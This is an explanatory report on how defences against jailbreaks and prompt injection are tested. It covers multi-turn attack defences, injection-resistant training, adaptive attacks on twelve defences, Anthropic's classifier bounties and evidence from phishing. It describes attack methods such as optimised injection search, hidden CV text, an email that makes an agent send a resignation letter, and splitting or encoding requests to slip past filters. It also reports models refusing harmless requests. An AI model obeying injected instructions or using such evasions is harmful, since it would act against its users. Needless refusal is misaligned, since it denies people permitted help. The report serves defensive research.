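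The retrained model also refused more of the requests in PHTest, a set of harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. Its refusal rate rose from 13.7% to 52.0%. Lu and colleagues found that the latents of such requests lay close to those of harmful ones, so training disrupted both. Their method, X-Boundary, adds a penalty that pushes the two groups apart. It matched circuit breaking against ActorAttack and Crescendo while refusing 28.7% of the PHTest requests.

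All of Lu and colleagues' multi-turn attacks were automated. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tested defences on conversations written by people. Its method makes the model assess the user's intent and write down a decision to comply or refuse before it answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model on the last turn of each conversation, either for the correct decision, which a simple rule can check, or for an answer that a separate judge model rates as safe. The training attacks came from five multi-turn families, including Crescendo and two tactics from Li and colleagues' catalogue.

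The human conversations came from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a collection of 537 successful jailbreaks that Li and colleagues released after their study. The table gives the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that were safe, with every defence trained on the same data.

| Defence | HarmBench, automated conversations | MultiBreak | MHJ, human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 59.8% | 38.0% |
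| Supervised training on safe answers | 79.5% | 87.0% | 55.1% |
| X-Boundary | 95.0% | 93.0% | 52.0% |
| ShallowDefend, rule-based reward | 99.5% | 96.6% | 58.5% |
| ShallowDefend, judge's reward | 98.2% | 99.2% | 71.1% |

With the rule-based reward, training removed nearly all the unsafe answers on HarmBench but only about a third of those on MHJ. The same training worked better on Qwen3-8B, which gave 97.6% safe answers on HarmBench and 75.2% on MHJ. X-Boundary beat supervised training by more than 15 points on HarmBench but scored slightly lower on MHJ's human conversations, so the automated tests again ranked the defences poorly. So training on conversations helps, but robustness to automated conversations carries over only partly to human ones.

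ShallowDefend also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, another test of unnecessary refusals, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% with the rule-based reward, and Qwen's rose from 7.2% to 26.4%.

All of these defended models have about 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to the much larger models that companies deploy. But size alone has not prevented jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says their team had jailbroken every model it tried to test, and credits recent progress mainly to developers' effort and investment.

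The MHJ scores do not predict how often a person would defeat ShallowDefend. The collection contains only conversations that had already worked on some model, which makes the test harder than a random sample of human attempts. But Ma and colleagues replayed the attackers' messages, which were written in response to other models, as a fixed script. Someone talking to the new model could change tactics after each refusal.

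## Defences trained on known attacks and tested by attackers who adapt

Replayed conversations are one example of a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence existed. Real attackers usually choose their attacks after the defence is in place, and testers can imitate them with adaptive attacks, which they design or optimise against that defence.

Much of the evidence comes from defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads for someone else. For example, a job applicant might add tiny text to a CV telling the employer's screening program to give it the highest score. The user is innocent, unlike in a jailbreak, and the hidden instruction may look harmless, so teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem. The danger is greatest for agents, models that can act for the user, for instance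 by sending email.

### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

A language model normally receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, compare this with early payphones, which sent control signals down the same channel as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls with a toy whistle of the right pitch. StruQ gives the model two channels. A program puts the instruction and the data in separate sections divided by reserved symbols, and removes any text from the data that could imitate the dividers. Some training examples have an extra instruction in the data section, which the model learns to ignore.

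In its developers' own tests, StruQ cut the success rate of every manual attack to under 2%. Against GCG, which uses gradients to search for attack text, the rate fell only from 97% to 58% on a Llama model. These tests therefore already showed part of StruQ's weakness to optimised attacks.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a later method with the same first author, trains the model on pairs of answers. It builds each training example as follows.

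1. Take a task and its data from a general collection, and insert the instruction from another task at the beginning or end of the data.
2. Record the original model's answer to the task without the insertion. This is the good answer, y.
3. Record its answer to the inserted task alone. This is the bad answer, ỹ.

Training uses DPO, which Sheshadri and colleagues also used against backdoors. It minimises

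−log σ( β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − β log [π(ỹ | x) / π₀(ỹ | x)] )

Here x is the input with the insertion, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the model favours the good answer over the bad one more strongly than the original model did.

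A training attack that is too predictable can damage a model's ordinary behaviour as well as leave gaps in its defences. An earlier version of the method always put the insertion at the end of the data, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 15.5% of the tasks when trained with insertions only at the end, and 84.5% when trained with insertions in both positions.

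Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 14.7% to 1.9%. On another benchmark, GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its four types of attack all repeat the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how well each one works on the defended system, and using the most promising to propose better ones.

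- **Gradients.** The program uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes the attacks, and training strengthens whatever earned it a high score.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries to the defended system.
- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

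For each defence, the team chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt the latents behind harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
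| StruQ | Separates instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on inserted instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data disrupt a test task | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed every time |
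| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The 95% against MELON assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded 76% of the time.

The static tests were a poor guide to these results. On the team's 80 AgentDojo scenarios, static attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who added a defence to this model and ran only the static tests could have credited the defence with a perfect score that the model already had without it.

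On the same scenarios, the median successful attack took 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 against the undefended Llama model. But a program can easily make the extra queries, and the success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues accept in the 2026 revision of their paper that it remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

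The score that guides an automated attack is itself a proxy for success, so the attacker can raise it without breaking the defence. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. These higher scores were not evidence of how well the defence worked, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand.

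The search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attacked, while people collectively succeeded in 100%. The comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the program had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The contest is better evidence that every defence had a weakness somebody could find than that a typical attacker would find it.

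### Fixed lists and attacks made during training

The objective of adversarial training includes an inner maximum, the search for the worst attack on the current model. Training on a fixed list of attacks removes this search. The attacks stay the same while the model changes, so the model can learn to resist everything on the list without becoming robust to a new attack of the same general kind. Nasr and colleagues argue that only training that optimises attacks against the model as it learns has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it searched.

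This argument fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign well, but it fits circuit breakers, whose training involves no attacker, less well. The study also offers little evidence that optimising attacks during training would have worked for text. Data Sentinel trained its detector with a minimax objective, and the detector still failed.

The inner search takes a lot of computation for text, where PGD's small steps do not work. GCG normally takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each, to find a string of about 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries for one attack, whereas Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps for a CIFAR-10 picture. Attacking each of about 19,000 training examples this way would take nearly five billion queries. *SecAlign* (2024), the direct predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, suggests optimising the injections against the model at every training step as an extension for later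 work.

### Training Gemini and the Atlas browser agent

Google DeepMind had encountered the difference between old and new attacks several months before Nasr and colleagues published their results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections that try to steal private information. Three automated attacks produced successful injections, and another program used these to write thousands more. The team then collected answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection, trained the model on them, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

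The table compares attack success rates before and after this training. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks, optimised against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New TAP attack, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New TAP attack, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| New Actor Critic attack, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
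| New Actor Critic attack, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| New Beam Search attack, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| New Beam Search attack, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

If the team had tested only on the stored attacks, it would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar, which may be why TAP did so much better on the calendar. But Beam Search failed on both, so the training did carry over to a new tool for one kind of attack. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of attack. A written warning placed after the untrusted data reduced TAP's success on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%.

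Attacks optimised against a defence sometimes do worse than reused ones. In tests of eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version of an attack did at least as well as the reused version in 16 of 24 cases. The team suspects that in the remaining cases the defended model was still vulnerable but gave the search a poor signal, much as gradient masking does with PGD. A tester therefore needs to try reused attacks as well as adaptive ones.

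OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing search for new attacks. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. This attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and then improve the injection. In one attack it found, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

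OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still work, and had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. This brings training closer to real conditions, where attackers adapt to each defence, because each new model is trained on attacks against its predecessor and then faces a new search for attacks. The company's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's hidden reasoning. But OpenAI published no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped. The company expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

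### Putting the search inside the loop

By October 2026, an academic team had made training of this kind affordable. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, use a language model to rewrite injections during training:

1. For each example in a batch, the attacking model proposes eight injections.
2. The model in training answers all of them, and a judge model scores how far each answer follows the injection.
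3. The program keeps the best injection and asks for eight more, for 30 rounds in all.
4. Training updates the model on the strongest of the 240 attempts and moves to the next batch.

Many of these queries can run at the same time. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The team also tried attacking the model's embeddings, which is faster, but found it ineffective here. In the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, training on embedding and latent attacks carried over well to text.

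The second change is to the loss. DPO compares the model in training with the original model on the injected input, where the original model often obeys the injection. Suppose the original model gives the good answer 10% of the time and the bad one 90%. A model in training that gives each answer half the time has improved the ratio of good to bad ninefold, which gives it a lower DPO loss. SecPO instead compares it with the original model on the same input without the injection. If the original model then gives 90% good answers and 1% bad ones, its ratio is 90 to 1, and the model in training is still far below that. The formula changes only by replacing π₀(y | x) and π₀(ỹ | x) with the probabilities for the clean input.

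The team also saved the attacks from the Llama run and trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on this fixed list. The table shows how often a search attack with up to 800 attempts succeeded on an instruction-following test.

| Model and source of the strong attacks | Simple insertions, DPO | Strong attacks, DPO | Strong attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, optimised during its own training | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
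| Qwen, reused from the Llama run | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |

With DPO, the attacks helped much more when the program optimised them against the model during training, as Nasr and colleagues would predict. But with the new loss, reusing a fixed list of attacks worked almost as well. Qwen did better than Llama against an attack based on reinforcement learning, whichever loss was used. A fixed list may therefore work if its attacks are strong enough, although a cleaner test would compare the two methods on the same model.

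The protection also carried over to agents. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the search attack succeeded against Qwen 78.8% of the time with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. Attacks that put instructions in images, which were absent from training, never succeeded in 1,600 attempts. The model's ability on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

These are the best results so far for an openly published defence of this kind, but only programs tested it, and people in the contest had found weaknesses that a similar automated search missed. The attacks that still succeeded often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on one large benchmark, the model also completed that task, which would make the attack harder to notice.

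### How much an attacker needs to see

One objection to *The Attacker Moves Second* is that real attackers may have less computing power and less feedback. Nasr and colleagues did not limit computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way that good encryption is. Computing power matters less for the search attack, since most of its successes took fewer than a hundred queries. Shi and colleagues likewise estimate that an attacker could build a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 model for under $10.

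A stronger objection is that someone who plants instructions on a web page may never see how the agent responded. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used a benchmark to measure how much this feedback helps an attacker. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the result of each, while the defending model starts afresh every time. Across 21 scenarios, with three models taking turns as attacker and defender, the success rates were as follows.

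| Defending model | First round only | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The increase could come from repeated attempts alone, without the attackers learning anything. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. A control experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while one that had the same number of attempts but could not see this history succeeded in none.

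Hiding the agent's responses should therefore help, but an attacker can often practise on another copy of the same product. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model and 11.8% on the other models. Remembering earlier rounds can also help the defending model. In another small experiment, it reduced the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

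The success rates in the table also cannot be used to rank the 12 defences. The team used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, and warns against comparing them. Defences tested on AgentDojo can be compared more closely, but their effect on ordinary tasks matters as well as their security. Adding PIGuard to the undefended Llama model lowered the search attack's success rate from 100% to 61%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57% to 31%.

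A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still stop a careless one. Nasr and colleagues accept this for models that screen text, and the same reasoning applies to Meta-SecAlign, which lowered the success rate of static attacks in their tests from 35% to 5%. The benefit depends on how many real attackers only reuse old attacks.

The comparisons of commercial models from 2026 are harder to interpret. Chen, Peng and colleagues report attack success rates of 20.8% against GPT-5.5, 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% against their own Qwen model on a benchmark of 1,838 strong but fixed injections. Each model ran in different software, which may account for some of the difference. Their model was about as secure as GPT-5.5 against the adaptive search on AgentDojo. They also found that Claude Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of the ordinary tasks on another agent benchmark, compared with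 83.3% for GPT-5.5, largely because it refused too many harmless requests.

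## Anthropic's jailbreak filters: a threat model stated in advance

In most of the earlier cases, developers built a defence against a convenient attacker, and somebody later compared that attacker with a more realistic one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started by describing the attacker it was worried about, someone trying to use Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) built filters against that attacker, then paid outsiders to act as that attacker.

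### An attacker who needs many answers

Sharma and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no scientific training and wants a model's help with a long technical process. This attacker needs reliable answers, because a non-expert can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They also need help with nearly every question that comes up, in much more detail than general knowledge provides. Sharma and colleagues call a way of prompting that meets these needs a universal jailbreak. It reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produces highly detailed harmful information.

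Under this definition, Sharma and colleagues let the attacker type anything but set a high bar for success. If they had counted any harmful output as a successful attack, one vague sentence would have mattered as much as a full set of instructions, and probably no useful model could have passed.

They illustrate the benefit with a simple model of a multi-step process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which favours the defence. A jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on similar ones, and an attacker can try again or look up the easier steps elsewhere.

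The definition leaves out an expert who needs only one missing detail. It also leaves out anyone who reaches the model by a route without filters. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A jailbreak test can't detect a gap like that because it measures only how well the filters work when they are on.

### Training data from written rules

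Anthropic's team first tried training the model to resist attacks that had succeeded, but the resistance did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore built two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Both are language models further trained on artificial examples that the team produced.

1. Write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes permitted and forbidden content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
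2. Have a language model without safety training write questions and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
4. Give a language model descriptions of known techniques and have it write new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
5. Add harmless examples from other sources, and train the classifiers to tell harmful from harmless.

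As the model writes, the output classifier estimates after each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold, and a lower estimate later can't restore it. To account for this, training gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far. If the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, training eventually uses 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so it penalises the false alarm at every later token.

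The attacker used in training is still a proxy, because it consists of a language model and a list of techniques the developers already knew. Because the team stated the threat in advance, it knew what to test for, but the training attacks still differed from the ones people would invent. The output classifier has an advantage over most of the defences in earlier sections because it looks for the information the attacker needs, whatever prompt produced it, much as a PDF detector can rely on the features an attack needs to work. An attacker can still ask the model to encode its answer, so the team also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

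### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic's first test was a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults in a system. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced jailbreakers and newcomers, and about 183 actively participated. Participants knew the system's general design. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions their method answered. They were told which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once.

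A language model graded each answer against a checklist made from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report passed on more than five questions. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

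The participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high. The team separately ran a tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. About 14% succeeded against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

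The result was strong, but the prototype refused too much to be sold as a product. It refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a filter can always become more robust by refusing more. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. A real attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system, so such errors belong in the attack set for the deployed system.

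### What the synthetic test predicted

The team then built smaller classifiers that refused far less often, and tested them on questions about chemical weapons. A program generated the test attempts by combining published jailbreaks, attacks from Anthropic's own testers and ways of disguising text. The held-out test set contained 5,681 attempts built from techniques that the team had not used to vary the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers.

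The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions. The 4.4% figure may be slightly too low, because the team chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by how they performed on its collection of jailbreaks. No single technique got the model to answer all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

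From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude. The test had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

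The low success rate in the synthetic test may have been accurate, since most attempts in the demonstration may well have failed too. But 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker needs only one method that works. The finding that no technique got answers to every question was more relevant to the stated threat, but it was a poor guide to what people could do in a week. The successful participants used familiar types of attack, such as codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for revealing words. The synthetic test had included some of these types, so its main weakness may have been that its attacks did not adapt to the classifiers' responses.

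It is harder to explain why the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak when the bounty had not, because the estimated hours were similar. The demonstration's classifiers were probably less strict than the prototype's. It also had more participants, fewer questions and an automatic grader that immediately showed whether an answer had passed. Anthropic points out that someone trying to make a weapon would have no such grader and would have to test the instructions by following them. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. These are good reasons to think the demonstration was easier than a real attack, though a real attacker could keep trying for more than a week and would not report a success.

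### What counts as success

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection to the headline result is fair, since "no universal jailbreak" is compatible with many partial ones, and participants did find them. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question in the bounty, and four on the hardest. Sharma and colleagues published these figures, so readers concerned with a different attacker can use them.

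The grading also influenced what participants tried. In many of the best reports, they reworded a forbidden question until it seemed harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. For these reports, the pass rates probably overstate the danger. But an answer earned its full reward once it reached half the unguarded model's detail, so participants had little reason to look for a more complete one. The bounty is therefore weaker evidence of how much detail a determined attacker could have obtained.

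### The 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later testing found in the original design. An attacker could get past the input classifier by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. An attacker could also get past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question.

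Such attacks can also make the model less capable. In one test, two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. This is a serious problem for the attacker in Anthropic's threat model, who cannot tell which answers are wrong. But the large difference between the two results suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

The new design uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. To reduce costs, later versions use a cheap first stage to check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the guarded model's own latents. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then scores those exchanges as

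0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × larger classifier's score

Anthropic tested four systems in further bounties, with eight questions each. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to at least six questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
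|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in compute are clear. Cunningham and colleagues also describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but the evidence for that is weak. If it were no better than the earlier two-stage system, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 1.7 high-risk attacks, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even if it were no better than the original design, that chance would be about 12%. These estimates make the simplifying assumption that every query is equally likely to reveal a new attack.

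The bounty rules also changed before the tests of the two-stage systems. Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and replaced four of the questions. The new rewards encouraged people to look for universal jailbreaks, the attack the company feared most. They also gave people less reason to report a method that answered six of the eight questions, so the count of high-risk attacks could fall even if the system had not improved. Comparisons between the first two systems and the last two are therefore less reliable than comparisons within each pair.

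The bounties also did not attract the strongest possible attackers. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the larger classifier, which may be a weakness. A gradual conversation might keep the score low, judging by Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests of a similar classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by human attackers as well.

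### Filters and release decisions in 2026

Anthropic has continued to adjust its filters since then. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure shows how well the company fixed a known weakness, but it is little evidence of how the filters would handle techniques nobody has found yet. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology. Filters built to stop would-be weapon makers also block some ordinary biologists, because the two groups ask overlapping questions.

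In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes mainly to work on alignment and on protecting the model's weights from theft. Amodei ties the required standard to the model's capabilities. A filter that was good enough for an earlier Claude may not be good enough for a later one, even if attackers have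 learned nothing new, because each successful jailbreak could give them more dangerous help.

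## What is known about how real attackers behave

Anthropic described its attacker before building its filters, but even a clear description can be wrong. Checking the description requires evidence of what attackers do, but they have no reason to publish their methods. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from phishing, in which a criminal imitates a company's website to collect passwords or payment details.

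### Phishing pages that confused a working detector

At a 2022 research seminar on machine learning security, industry participants repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, the vast majority of which were simply unlike anything in its training data.

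Two researchers examined 100 evasive pages and tried to infer how each one had confused the detector. The table gives their most common answers.

| Apparent trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Four rarer tricks, such as background patterns and disguised "log in" text, bring the total to 147. Some pages evidently used several tricks, so the counts can't be added up to find the share of pages that used simple tricks. But none of the eleven tricks requires a gradient, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques have been known for decades.

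The sample was poorly suited to finding optimised attacks because it contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, whereas a fully successful attack would have made it confident that the page was harmless. People looking at a page would also miss changes too small to see. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reprints the counts, adds that only the attackers could confirm what they had done and why. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

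A larger study avoids the first of these problems. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) ran six detectors on 451,514 phishing pages from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, so it could also examine pages that a detector had confidently passed. The detectors missed an average of 38.6% of the 312,355 pages that imitated brands they knew. The missed pages included 13 kinds of visible alteration, such as a Facebook logo in capitals and a different font. However, many misses involved no evasion. Adding newer logos to one detector's reference list raised its detection rate from 74.5% to 88.0%, which removed about half of its misses. In those cases, the phishers had apparently just copied a logo that was not on the list. These detectors also came from research papers, so criminals had little reason to optimise attacks against them.

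A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector, but the changes that get it past the detector don't have to be small. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* reports two experiments with 470 people, which found that replacing a page's whole background could get it past a commercial detector and still fool users. Users noticed typing errors more easily. A new background, like the borders added around a pirated boxing match, is far outside any usual norm bound. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people pages that had got past a commercial detector, without saying that the study was about phishing. Most of the pages supplied by the detector's vendor were poorly made, but some of the better ones fooled nearly everyone.

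### What companies let outsiders do

Whether an attacker can compute gradients depends partly on what the target makes available. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what third parties could access in one of their projects. Of these, 75.5% said outsiders had no access to the model itself, and 7.7% said the model was public. Only 4.1% described a system that met the requirements for white-box evasion. Dropping the requirement to see the model raised the figure to 34.6%.

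The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

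Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the range of query counts that is rarest in practice. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. Counting those systems, 24.1% of respondents allow enough queries for such an attack. Reducing the attack to 100 queries would raise this only to 28.9%. For most of the other systems, the attacker gets fewer than 100 queries or none, and has to prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers.

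Access to training data was rarer still. Nearly 72% of respondents said outsiders had none, and 6.6% said the data was public. Most of the poisoning papers in the comparison assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the data. But attackers may have an indirect route, because many companies with private training sets took some of the data from public sources. In addition, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, which might already contain a backdoor.

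These figures describe opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. The team ran the survey between April and July 2023 and did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A public chatbot has to accept queries from strangers, so the survey probably understates how exposed today's language model products are.

### Attacking a whole product

An attacker also has to get past the other defenses around the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer gets little of the feedback needed to search for an input that evades detection.

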